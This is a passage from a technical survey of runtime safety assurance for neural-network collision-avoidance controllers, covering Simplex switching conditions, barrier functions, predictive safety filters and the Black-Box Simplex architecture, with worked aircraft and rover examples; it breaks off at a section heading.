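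Fighter aircraft already carry an automatic override of this kind. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force began to install on F-16s in 2014, rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto-GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified main controller in this case was the pilot, but the monitor works the same way regardless of who or what is flying. Avoiding the ground is simpler than avoiding other aircraft, though, because the ground does not move.

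### Recoverable states and the switching condition

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module chooses between an advanced controller and a baseline controller at regular intervals. The proof covers the decision module and the baseline controller, and it doesn't require proving anything about the advanced controller.

A state is admissible if it meets the safety requirement at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At 31 metres the state is admissible, even if the wingman is closing too fast to turn away in time. The decision module therefore needs a stricter standard, called recoverability. A state is recoverable if switching to the backup controller at that point would keep the system safe from then on. The definition sets no time limit because nobody knows in advance how long the backup controller will need to overcome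 the system's momentum.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, turn this into a switching rule. At each decision, the decision module takes the current state $x$ and the advanced controller's command $u$ and computes the states that the system can reach before the next decision, a time $\Delta t$ later. The advanced controller stays in charge only if

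$$\text{Reach}_{\le \Delta t}(x,u)\cap \mathcal{U}=\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Reach}_{=\Delta t}(x,u)\subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of recoverable ones. The first condition means that nothing goes wrong during the interval, which matters for aircraft fast enough to cross the NMAC zone between two checks. The second means that the backup will still work at the end of it. If either condition fails, the baseline controller takes over. This test is known as the forward switching condition.

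The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts in a recoverable state, and each time the decision module lets the advanced controller continue, the next state is also recoverable. The module tests each command before the system carries it out, so when a command fails the test, the current state is still recoverable and the baseline controller can take over.

The guarantee depends on the implementation as well as the logic. Sha requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the backup, and that the backup always runs on time. Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware because Simplex is not designed to tolerate hardware failures. The model used to compute the reachable states must also match the real system.

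### Why checking the next state is too late

A small rover shows the difference between admissible and recoverable states in numbers. In Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the rover has to stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. It travels at up to 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its baseline controller starts by braking as hard as possible. The distance it needs to stop from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ is

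$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 1.6} = 0.2 \text{ metres}$$

The rover's distance sensors can miss up to 0.01 metres of an obstacle that protrudes between two of them. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest reading is at least 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 metres. A naive check would require only that the next reading stays above 0.21 metres, the safety distance plus the sensor margin. Suppose the neural controller drives straight at an obstacle at full speed, covering 0.08 metres per step.

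| Reading now (m) | Next reading if it drives on (m) | Naive check (0.21 m) | Recoverability check (0.41 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.47 | drive on | drive on |
| 0.47 | 0.39 | drive on | brake, stops at 0.27 m |
| 0.39 | 0.31 | drive on | |
| 0.31 | 0.23 | drive on | |
| 0.23 | 0.15 | brake, stops at 0.03 m | |

The naive check approves only admissible states, and the rover still ends up far inside the safety distance.

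A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying at some minimum speed, so its backup controller needs a manoeuvre that stays safe for as long as it continues. A rover, by contrast, can stand next to a fixed obstacle and remain safe indefinitely. The intruder is also moving, so the braking formula has to be replaced by the geometry of the two flight paths.

In the earlier head-on encounter, both aircraft fly at 600 feet per second. If the ownship's only escape is a strong right turn, it needs about 5.7 seconds to move 500 feet sideways. The aircraft close about 6,800 feet in that time, so the encounter is unrecoverable if the turn starts any closer. The decision module makes one decision per second, so it has to intervene once the distance falls below about 8,000 feet, unless the network is already turning the ownship. A module that checked only whether the aircraft would be outside the NMAC zone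 one second later would not intervene until they were less than 1,700 feet apart. A strong turn would then move the ownship only about 30 feet sideways before the aircraft met.

The boundary also shifts with speed and heading. At 300 feet per second, the ownship needs about eight seconds to move the same distance sideways, because a slower aircraft moves sideways more slowly at a given turn rate.

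### Handing control back and retraining the network

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller kept control after a switch until someone manually re-enabled the advanced controller. An aircraft using this design for collision avoidance could have to abandon its mission after one close encounter. Phan and colleagues add a reverse switching condition, which returns control to the network once the danger has passed, and they retrain the network while the baseline controller is active.

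If control returned to the network as soon as the forward switching condition stopped holding, the two controllers might alternate every few steps. Phan and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. The decision module can simulate the network for several steps and hand back control only if no forward switch would occur during them, or it can require extra distance from the boundary. The rover uses the second method and waits until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for five steps at full speed before the 0.41-metre limit. A third option is a minimum waiting time, or dwell time, which Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use in a Simplex design for a delivery robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*.

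Retraining uses the commands that the network continues to output while the baseline controller is in control. These commands are not executed, but a simulation computes where each one would have led. The network receives a large penalty if the command was unrecoverable and an ordinary performance score otherwise.

Phan and colleagues ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting positions, and the backup took over in 456 of the runs. The resulting 70,974 training updates improved the network considerably. They measured the improvement by running each version of the network without its backup from the same 1,000 starting positions and counting the runs in which it triggered the switching condition.

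| Training updates during operation | Switching condition triggered | Target reached | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| about 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| about 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| about 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less than these updates did, probably because retraining concentrates on situations in which the network fails. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, which makes the improvement easier to achieve than it would be in traffic. Eight unsafe commands in 1,000 runs would also be far too many for an aircraft without a backup, so the safety guarantee still comes from switching to the backup.

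The penalties were essential. In a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network with a backup controller in place. One replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement, which gave it no signal that its original command was wrong. The other trained the network on its original command with a penalty. After a million steps, the networks trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did.

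### The APL fallback controller

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* (2019), Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues at APL built a backup controller for aircraft from proofs about individual escape manoeuvres. The controller has a library of seven plans, all within the advisory rules of ACAS X. Each plan is a sequence of vertical advisories, and the last continues indefinitely so that a proof about the plan has no time limit. For example, one plan is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more for one second and then at 2,500 or more.

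For each plan, a formula gives the smallest vertical separation that could occur when the aircraft's horizontal positions coincide. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the formula correct in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and generated the controller's code for this calculation directly from the proof. The controller uses the results to sort states into four regions:

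- **Safeable:** the aircraft can do anything in its normal repertoire until the next decision, and at least one plan will still avoid an NMAC.
- **Critical:** at least one plan works if it starts now, but none is certain to work one decision later.
- **Unsafe:** no plan is guaranteed to work, though the aircraft may still miss each other.
- **Fail:** an NMAC has happened or no plan can prevent it.

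In a safeable state, the backup controller does not interfere. In a critical state, it accepts the main controller's advisory only if that advisory is the next step of a safe plan. Otherwise, it issues a safe advisory itself. It therefore takes over at the last moment when a safe plan is still certain to be available.

That moment comes early for a human pilot. If both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the only escape is the 1,500-feet-per-minute climb from the earlier example, the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The controller allows for a pilot who reacts five seconds late, so the advisory has to come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet. In practice it has to come even earlier, because the proof also allows for the pilot manoeuvring freely during the delay.

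The APL team tested the fallback controller on a 2016 version of ACAS X. That version chose advisories using a score table rather than a neural network, but the fallback controller checks only the advisories, not how they were chosen. The researchers selected states in which a safe advisory existed but ACAS X issued one that could lead to an NMAC. The fallback controller eliminated every NMAC when sensor noise stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs.

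In the next test, the controller was configured for perfect sensors but received noisy data. ACAS X alone had an NMAC in about 90 percent of these encounters. The rate fell to about 45 percent when the safety controller adjusted ACAS X's scores, and was lower still when the safety controller acted alone. Its guarantee did not apply in this test, so it fell back on choosing the plan with the largest worst-case separation.

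The difference was much smaller in a broader sample of 500,000 encounters modelled on US airspace. The NMAC probability fell from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. This 3.6 percent improvement is less than twice the combined standard deviation of the two estimates. Kouskoulas and colleagues conclude that the sample contains few of the dangerous states they had selected. The broad average is therefore a poor measure of how well the controller handles those states.

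All these results assume that neither aircraft turns. The team chose this because they expected ACAS X to perform best in such encounters.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the network's command completely, even if a slight change would have been enough. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, apply the method to uncrewed aircraft that all run the same filter. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A command $u$ is allowed if it satisfies

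$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

The first two terms, $L_f h$ and $L_g h\,u$, add up to the rate at which $h$ changes. Only the second depends on the command. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$, for example, $h$ may fall by at most 100 per second when it is 1,000 and 1 per second when it is 10. When $h$ is zero, it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

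At each step, a solver finds the allowed command closest to the network's command $\hat u$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to the inequality above and } Au \ge b$$

The condition $Au \ge b$ represents the aircraft's limits on speed, turn rate and climb rate. If the network's command already satisfies both constraints, it passes through unchanged. Because the constraints are linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, which solvers can handle quickly enough for use in flight.

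The program has no solution if every command within the aircraft's limits violates the inequality. This happens with the obvious choice of $h$, the squared distance between two aircraft minus the square of the minimum distance. Suppose they are flying head-on at the same altitude, exactly the minimum distance apart. Turning or climbing has no immediate effect on the distance, and the aircraft can slow down but not stop, so $h$ still falls. The solver then returns no command, and engineers would have to program a separate response that the guarantee does not cover.

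Squires and colleagues avoid this by building $h$ from an evading manoeuvre, such as a steady turn:

$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\, \rho(\hat x(\tau))$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance measure just described, and $\hat x(\tau)$ is the predicted state after $\tau$ seconds of the manoeuvre, so $h$ measures how close the aircraft would get if the manoeuvre began now. Flying the manoeuvre cannot lower this value, because the path still ahead is always part of the original path. If $h$ is differentiable, the manoeuvre therefore satisfies the inequality in any safe state, and the program has at least one solution.

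This filter's safe states are exactly those from which the evading manoeuvre avoids a collision. In Simplex terms, they are the recoverable states of a backup that flies that manoeuvre. A barrier function changes how the system intervenes, but the system still needs a working backup.

### The difficulty of proving the backup

The Simplex argument assumes that the backup is easy to verify, which is doubtful for an aircraft because its motion is nonlinear and its controls have hard limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that if control inputs were unlimited, systematic methods could construct a set of states in which the system can always remain. With limited inputs, the general solution requires solving a differential equation, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

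Reachability analysis has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the computation it requires tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that its over-approximation gets looser over longer time horizons. Recoverability is the worst case because it has no time limit. An overly cautious result does not endanger the aircraft, but it labels many recoverable states as unrecoverable and causes unnecessary switches.

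Yang and colleagues use barrier certificates, functions that separate recoverable from unrecoverable states without the need to trace every path. An optimisation program searches for the function, and a separate solver checks the result for numerical errors. Reachability analysis then has to cover only the short interval until the next decision. Yang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a water tank with one continuous variable and a car with two. Even Squires and colleagues' simplified model of two aircraft has eight continuous variables, so these examples do not show whether the method works for aircraft.

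The APL team made the problem manageable by restricting the backup to seven vertical plans. As a result, a state counts as unsafe if none of the seven is sure to work, even if a turn would. Singletary and colleagues, who flew their filter on an F-16, start from a small set of states that they assume the backup can maintain, such as level flight. During flight, the system simulates the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time and checks that the aircraft would stay within the limits and end inside that set. Only the small set needs a proof in advance. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture removes the need for a verified backup.

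### Interference between the two controllers

A backup controller can prevent an NMAC but also keep the ownship from reaching its next waypoint. If the waypoint lies beyond an intruder flying parallel to the ownship, the network turns towards the waypoint, the backup turns away, and the network turns back as soon as it regains control. This cycle could continue for as long as the intruder stays alongside.

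Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) report in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the APL team recognised this problem with its own fallback architecture. They describe it as possible but do not say how often it occurs. The team took it seriously enough to start a second project, which tried to verify a collision avoidance network directly and led to Genin and colleagues' work on checking only critical states.

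The rover experiment gives some idea of how much time an intervention can take. In the 456 runs with a switch, the baseline controller controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, or about 156 steps per run. The average run of the initial network without a backup lasted only 139 steps. The baseline controller was crude. It stopped the rover, picked a safe heading at random and drove until the rover was clear of obstacles. An aircraft that turns away from one intruder should lose less time, but in dense traffic it may have to turn away repeatedly.

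Reverse switching margins, retraining and barrier functions all address this problem but have different drawbacks. A wider margin reduces switching back and forth but keeps the backup controller active for longer. Retraining makes interventions rarer, but the evidence so far comes from tasks much simpler than air traffic.

Barrier functions make the smallest change at each moment, but these changes can still add up to a poor flight path. *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which using a barrier function brought two fixed-wing aircraft closer to colliding than they would have been without it, although the function still kept them safe. In other cases, the function classified aircraft as unsafe however far apart they started. The likely cause is that such a function evaluates every state by the outcome of one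 particular manoeuvre. The paper proposes learning the function from data instead, which may make it less restrictive, but the learned function would need its own safety proof.

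## Checking every backup plan during flight

The Black-Box Simplex Architecture checks backup plans during flight, so the backup controller does not have to be verified in advance for every state the network might steer the aircraft into. The aircraft needs only one safe plan from its current state. At every decision, the unverified backup controller proposes a complete escape plan, and a trusted decision module simulates it from that state. The aircraft starts the plan only if the entire simulation is safe. The module also keeps the last plan that passed, so the aircraft can follow it if a new one fails.

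Mehmood, Bak and colleagues introduced the idea in *Safe CPS from unsafe controllers* (2021). CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under computer control. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues set out the full theory and extended it to groups of vehicles. Their proofs treat both controllers as black boxes, using no information about how either one works, so each can be a neural network, an optimisation program or software with bugs.

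### The stored plan and the control cycle

In classical Simplex, the advanced and baseline controllers each send a command to the decision module. In Black-Box Simplex, the advanced controller sends its command to the baseline controller, which builds a plan that begins with this command and continues with the baseline controller's own commands. If the plan is safe, the aircraft can execute the advanced controller's command for one step and still escape afterwards. The decision module checks plans and stores one, but does not produce any.

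The model of the aircraft advances in steps:

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the state at step $i$, $u_i$ is the command and $w_i$ is a disturbance such as a gust. If the system controls several aircraft, $x_i$ describes all of them and $u_i$ contains a command for each.

A plan is a finite list of commands. The decision module holds one plan, $s$, and handles it with two functions:

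$$\text{dm}_{\text{update}}(x, s, t) = s' \qquad\qquad \text{dm}_{\text{step}}(s') = (u, s'')$$

The update function checks a proposed plan $t$ from state $x$. It sets $s' = t$ if it accepts the plan and $s' = s$ if it rejects it. The step function removes the first command from the list for execution and keeps the rest. When only one command remains, the function issues it without removing it, so the last command of a plan repeats forever.

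One control cycle has five operations:

1. The advanced controller reads the state $x_i$ and outputs a command $z_i$.
2. The baseline controller outputs a plan $t_i$ whose first command is $z_i$.
3. The decision module checks $t_i$ and either stores it or keeps the old plan $s_i$.
4. The step function takes the first command, $u_i$, off the stored plan. What remains is $s_{i+1}$.
5. The aircraft executes $u_i$ and moves to the state $x_{i+1}$.

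This cycle has no separate switch between the controllers. If the module rejects a plan, the aircraft continues on the old one, and the network regains control as soon as a later plan passes. The design therefore doesn't need the extra distance or waiting time that Phan and colleagues, among others, use for handing control back. However, it doesn't prevent frequent switching.

### Permanently safe plans

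The theory adds four definitions to the earlier notion of an admissible state, one that is safe at that moment.

- A command sequence is **permanently safe** from a state if every later state is admissible when the aircraft follows the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur.
- A command is **recoverable** if it leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists.
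- A decision module is **correct** if it accepts only permanently safe sequences.
- A decision module is **optimal** if it accepts all permanently safe sequences and no others.

No simulation can run forever, so the check also needs an argument about the last command. For aircraft, a convenient ending is straight flight at constant speed. If $p$ is the position of one aircraft relative to another at the end of the plan and $v$ is its relative velocity, the distance $d$ after a further time $t$ satisfies

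$$d(t)^2 = \lVert p\rVert^2 + 2t\,(p\cdot v) + t^2\lVert v\rVert^2$$

This is a parabola that opens upwards, so once the distance starts to grow, it keeps growing, and the simulation can stop. Sheikhi and colleagues mention other endings, such as a car pulling over and stopping, a drone landing, or a group of fixed-wing aircraft flying in separate circles until a human intervenes. Circling counts as permanently safe only because the model leaves out fuel, but it would still give an operator plenty of time.

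### The safety theorem

The theorem assumes that the module is correct and starts with a plan that is permanently safe from the initial state. If both assumptions hold, every state the system reaches is admissible, regardless of what the two controllers output.

Sheikhi and colleagues prove this by induction, showing that at the start of every cycle, the stored plan is permanently safe if followed from the current state.

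- **Start.** This holds in the first cycle by assumption.
- **Update.** The module either keeps its plan, which is permanently safe, or replaces it with one that passed a correct check. The stored plan is permanently safe in both cases.
- **Step.** The aircraft executes the plan's first command. The plan is safe for every disturbance in the model, so the next state is admissible whichever disturbance occurs. For the same reason, the remaining commands are permanently safe from that state, and the next cycle starts with a safe plan.

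The initial plan only has to work from a single state, so it is usually much easier to find than a verified backup controller. Robots that start at rest can stay where they are, and the simulated F-16s in Sheikhi and colleagues' study start with a plan to fly in clockwise circles. A system that a pilot switches on mid-flight would need an initial plan at that moment.

A third premise, contained in the definition of permanent safety, is that the model $f$ and its set of possible disturbances cover the aircraft's real motion. If a real gust is stronger than any in the model, the aircraft may reach a state from which the stored plan is no longer safe. The theorem then gives no guarantee until the module correctly checks and accepts a new plan from the aircraft's actual state.

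Like Bak and Tran's proofs, the theorem covers only the state at each step, so the simulation also has to check that the aircraft stay far enough apart between steps. Sheikhi and colleagues' aircraft check, by contrast, requires the safe distance at all times.

### Why safety alone is not enough

A decision module that rejects every plan is correct. The safety theorem applies to it, and the aircraft fly their initial plan forever. For the F-16s, this would mean circling without ever approaching their destinations. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. It states that the aircraft always executes the advanced controller's command if three conditions hold:

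- The advanced controller's command is recoverable in every state that occurs.
- The baseline controller is optimal, meaning that it produces a permanently safe plan beginning with the advanced controller's command whenever one exists.
- The decision module is optimal.

The proof starts with a single cycle. The network's command is recoverable, so at least one permanently safe plan begins with it. The baseline controller produces such a plan, though not necessarily the same one. The decision module accepts this plan, and the aircraft executes the plan's first command, which is the network's. The same argument applies in every later cycle.

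With disturbances, this proof must count a command as recoverable only if a single list of subsequent commands works for all disturbances. Suppose a gust may push the ownship left or right during the next second, and it could then escape only by turning left in one case and only by turning right in the other. No single list covers both cases, so the command flown during that second isn't recoverable. This definition therefore excludes some commands that a pilot would consider safe because the pilot could react to the gust.

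Real systems will rarely meet the theorem's conditions, because a neural backup sometimes proposes a bad plan and a cautious check rejects some safe ones. The theorem is mostly useful for diagnosing why an aircraft did not execute the network's command. Either the command was unrecoverable, the backup missed a safe plan, or the module failed to accept one.

### Four cycles of an encounter

Suppose that in the earlier head-on encounter, the network is guiding its aircraft to a waypoint behind the intruder. Both aircraft fly at 600 feet per second. In the model, the intruder flies straight, and turns take effect immediately. The decision module requires at least 500 feet of horizontal separation.

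In the table below, S means one second of straight flight, and R and L mean one second of turning right or left at 3 degrees per second. The last letter of each plan repeats forever. The module begins with the plan R R R R S.

| Cycle | Distance (ft) | Network's command | Proposed plan | Verdict | Plan stored after the check | Executed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | S | S R R R R S | safe | S R R R R S | S |
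| 2 | 10,800 | S | S R L R L S | unsafe | R R R R S | R |
| 3 | 9,600 | L | L R R R R S | out of time | R R R S | R |
| 4 | 8,400 | S | S R R S | safe | S R R S | S |

In cycle 1, the proposed plan keeps the aircraft about 880 feet apart. The module accepts it, and the network's commands take effect for one second.

In cycle 2, the backup alternates between right and left turns. Its plan would take the aircraft past each other at about 60 feet, so the module rejects it and executes the first command of the stored plan. The network's command was harmless, because flying straight for another second and then turning right for four seconds would have left about 750 feet between the aircraft. Here, the backup's mistake takes control away from the network but doesn't endanger the aircraft.

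In cycle 3, the network proposes a turn back to the original course, and the check does not finish in time. The proposed plan would have kept the two aircraft about 660 feet apart, but the module treats an unfinished check as a failed one, so the ownship continues on the stored plan. If no later plan passed, the stored plan would still take the ownship past the intruder at a distance of about 880 feet.

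In cycle 4, the module accepts a plan that leaves about 815 feet, and the network is back in control.

### What engineers still have to trust

Black-Box Simplex can use a backup that has not been proven safe, but its guarantee still depends on the model, the check, the estimate of the aircraft's state and the execution of commands.

The model has to predict what every relevant vehicle will do, including any intruder outside the system's control. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that conventional offline proofs need an accurate model too. However, the Black-Box module simulates whole plans during flight, whereas the classical decision module only applies a switching rule that engineers worked out beforehand. The Black-Box approach therefore requires more of the software that runs in flight to be trustworthy.

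The check is easy to get wrong. In a study with small robots, Sheikhi and colleagues accept a plan if the robots keep their minimum distance throughout and if, at the end, lines drawn ahead of each robot in its direction of travel never cross. They argue that such robots cannot collide later, but two robots driving towards each other on parallel tracks 1 unit apart have lines that never cross and still come within 1 unit of each other, below the required 1.7. The baseline controller in that study drives the robots outwards from a common centre, so this case may never have come up, but a module with this rule is still not correct in the sense of the theorem. Calculating the closest approach from the distance formula above would fix the problem.

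For the F-16s, the check uses a standard numerical integrator written in Python. Such integrators adjust their step size to keep the estimated error small, but they don't guarantee a bound on the actual error, so the theorem's guarantee for these aircraft also depends on the accuracy of the integration. If the state or the dynamics are uncertain, the module has to use reachability analysis instead of simulation.

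The check starts from the estimated state, so if the sensors misplace the intruder, the result applies to a different encounter. Commands also have to take effect on time. The formal cycle treats the first four operations as instantaneous, but during a 0.8-second check the ownship flies 480 feet before the new command begins. A real system could handle this by planning from the state predicted for the end of the check, since the command to execute in the meantime has already been chosen.

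The controllers may also fail to produce an output, for example because of an infinite loop. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend a time limit on both controllers and on the check, and suggest running the controllers on separate hardware so that a software crash cannot affect the decision module. A missed deadline is safe because the aircraft continues on its stored plan. But if deadlines are missed too often, the aircraft spends much of its time following old escape plans, and Sheikhi and colleagues consider the architecture unsuitable for systems where this happens.

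### Predictive safety filters

The practice of keeping a safe plan in reserve predates Black-Box Simplex and comes from model-predictive control. A model-predictive controller looks for the best sequence of commands over a limited horizon, executes the first command, and repeats the optimisation from the new state. To avoid plans that make safety impossible to maintain just beyond the horizon, designers often require the planned path to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

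Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used this method to build a predictive safety filter for any learned controller. In its simplest form, the filter receives the network's command $u_{\mathcal L}$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\mathcal L} - u_0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{j+1}=f(x_j,u_j),\;\; x_j\in\mathbb X,\;\; u_j\in\mathbb U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S$$

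where $\mathbb X$ and $\mathbb U$ contain the permitted states and commands, $N$ is the length of the plan and $\mathcal S$ is the terminal set. Like a barrier-function filter, it changes the network's command as little as possible, but here a command is allowed if a safe plan begins with it.

When no full-length plan exists, the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter than that of its last successful plan. If the model is exact, this shorter problem always has a solution, because the rest of the earlier plan solves it. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the horizon eventually shrinks to zero. By then the system is inside the terminal set, and the known controller takes over. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes a similar fallback for a simpler class of systems. The stored plan therefore predates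 Black-Box Simplex, which adds the ability to take the plan from any source, including a neural network that was never designed to satisfy formal constraints.

This difference matters for aircraft because their dynamics are nonlinear. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes, this makes the filter's problem nonconvex, which generally means a solver may miss a good solution or take too long to find it. Checking a given plan is easier than searching for one. But the filter can make a small correction where Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject, and the filter doesn't need a separate backup to find a plan. In cycle 2 of the example, a filter with a good solver would have let the network keep flying straight.

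Both methods need a known safe ending, either a terminal set or a last command that can repeat forever. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method guarantees safety with a chosen probability and plans with a margin that grows along the path, whereas Black-Box Simplex requires a plan to remain safe under every disturbance in the model.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small deviations from the model can make a safety filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem, with constraints relaxed so that it always has a solution, to steer the system back towards states where the original filter works. Black-Box Simplex has no such recovery mechanism. If a gust makes the stored plan unsafe and the backup finds no safe replacement, the module continues with the stored plan.

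### Contingency control

Contingency model-predictive control also computes an escape at every step, but it neither stores the escape nor switches to it. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) optimises two plans together, one that follows the desired path and one that handles a specific emergency engineers have identified. Both plans must start with the same command, which the vehicle executes before computing both again. Every command it executes is therefore compatible with both plans, so it never has to switch between them.

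In a test of a contingency controller, an automated Volkswagen GTI turned left onto polished ice. The controller's normal plan assumed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and its contingency plan assumed ice with a coefficient of 0.10. A controller without a contingency plan followed the centre of the lane and slid off the road. The contingency controller approached the turn wide, steered earlier and drifted only 20 centimetres over the edge. Adding the contingency plan raised the average computing time from 4.5 to 11 milliseconds.

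The result is good for a car on ice, but those 20 centimetres show that the method doesn't prove safety. The optimiser may violate the road boundary at a high penalty, so a violation is unlikely but possible. The method also protects only against the emergency that the engineers specified. Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) acknowledge this limit in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* for a later version tested with an obstacle that suddenly enters the road. Sheikhi and colleagues add that both plans must come from the same specially built optimiser, whereas Black-Box Simplex accepts two independent controllers of any design.

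### Choosing when to switch

Model predictive shielding is closer to Black-Box Simplex. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) simulates one step of the learned controller, followed by a fixed backup policy. It allows the learned command if the simulated system reaches, within a set number of steps, a region where the backup is certain to keep it safe. Only that region needs a proof in advance, as with Singletary and colleagues' F-16 filter.

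When the check fails, shielding runs the backup policy again from the current state, while Black-Box Simplex replays a stored list of commands. Replaying the list guarantees that the commands are the ones the module checked, whereas a backup that involves randomness, or an optimiser with a time limit, could behave differently on a second run. But a fixed list can't respond to a gust as a policy can, so uncertainty about the aircraft's position grows as the list continues.

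Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that shielding, which checks only a switch to the backup after one step, can be needlessly strict. Sometimes the backup would fail if it started now but would work a few seconds later, once the main controller has made more progress. A method called gatekeeper tries many switching times and chooses the latest safe one. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the main controller in charge in every state where shielding does, and sometimes in others.

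In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a corridor while a faster obstacle that filled the whole width repeatedly came through. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. With shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal, and the main controller was in charge for 55.3 percent of the steps. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once until the obstacle passed, then reached the goal, and the main controller was in charge for 87.5 percent of the steps. Both percentages are averages over only five trials. Gatekeeper took about 11 milliseconds per decision when it tested the switching times one after another, but 1.3 milliseconds, the same as shielding, when it tested them in parallel.

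Black-Box Simplex also takes only the first command of each plan from the network. Its baseline controller supplies the rest, which can include the commands that the network would probably issue next. A designer could therefore use gatekeeper's search inside the baseline controller, and both theorems would still hold.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) analyses a scheme that requires only one predicted state, not necessarily the last, to lie in the safe set. If that state is ten steps ahead, the controller has a guarantee for ten steps, during which it tries to find a later state in the set. Like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, this gives the controller several chances to find a replacement. The guarantee assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

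### Extensions to groups of vehicles

The original decision module accepts or rejects one plan for the whole group, so a conflict between two aircraft returns every aircraft to the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues' later version, command blending, can keep some aircraft on the new plan. If the module rejects a proposed plan, it switches one aircraft to its stored commands and checks the mixture, then switches more aircraft until a mixture passes. In the worst case, every aircraft returns to the stored plan, which is already known to be safe. The safety theorem still applies because the module checks every mixture before using it, but the repeated checks take time. *MAMPS* (2019) had introduced a similar selective fallback for model predictive shielding.

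Other recent methods give each vehicle its own plans. In *R3R* (2025), vehicles replan at different moments and broadcast trajectories that are certified safe for all time. No vehicle may choose a new trajectory that conflicts with one its neighbours have already committed to. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) applies the same combination of a mission trajectory and a backup to urban air traffic.

*Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) presents a scheme that needs no communication between vehicles. Each vehicle keeps its escape plan inside its own region of space, and these regions never overlap because all vehicles calculate them by the same rule. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) develops a similar scheme for vehicles that can sense only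 part of their surroundings. In both, the escape plan ends at a safe equilibrium, such as standing still. Studt and Schildbach note that some aircraft have no such resting state and would instead need a region in which they can keep moving safely, which a holding circle could provide. Their proof also assumes an exact model.

Black-Box Simplex has had some influence outside vehicle control. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants, cites it as a precedent for treating an AI component as untrusted. *ADMITBench* evaluates each piece of advice independently, but it does not control a plant in real time or claim a formal safety guarantee.

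## Tests with simulated robots and F-16 aircraft

Sheikhi and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in simulation on small robots and on F-16s. In both studies the vehicles start evenly spaced around a circle, and the advanced controller sends each one to the opposite side, so all the direct paths meet at the centre. No controller in either study has a safety proof. The theorem guarantees safety if the decision module is correct, so the tests are mostly useful for examining whether engineers can write a correct check that runs fast enough and whether the vehicles still reach their destinations.

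### Robots crossing a circle

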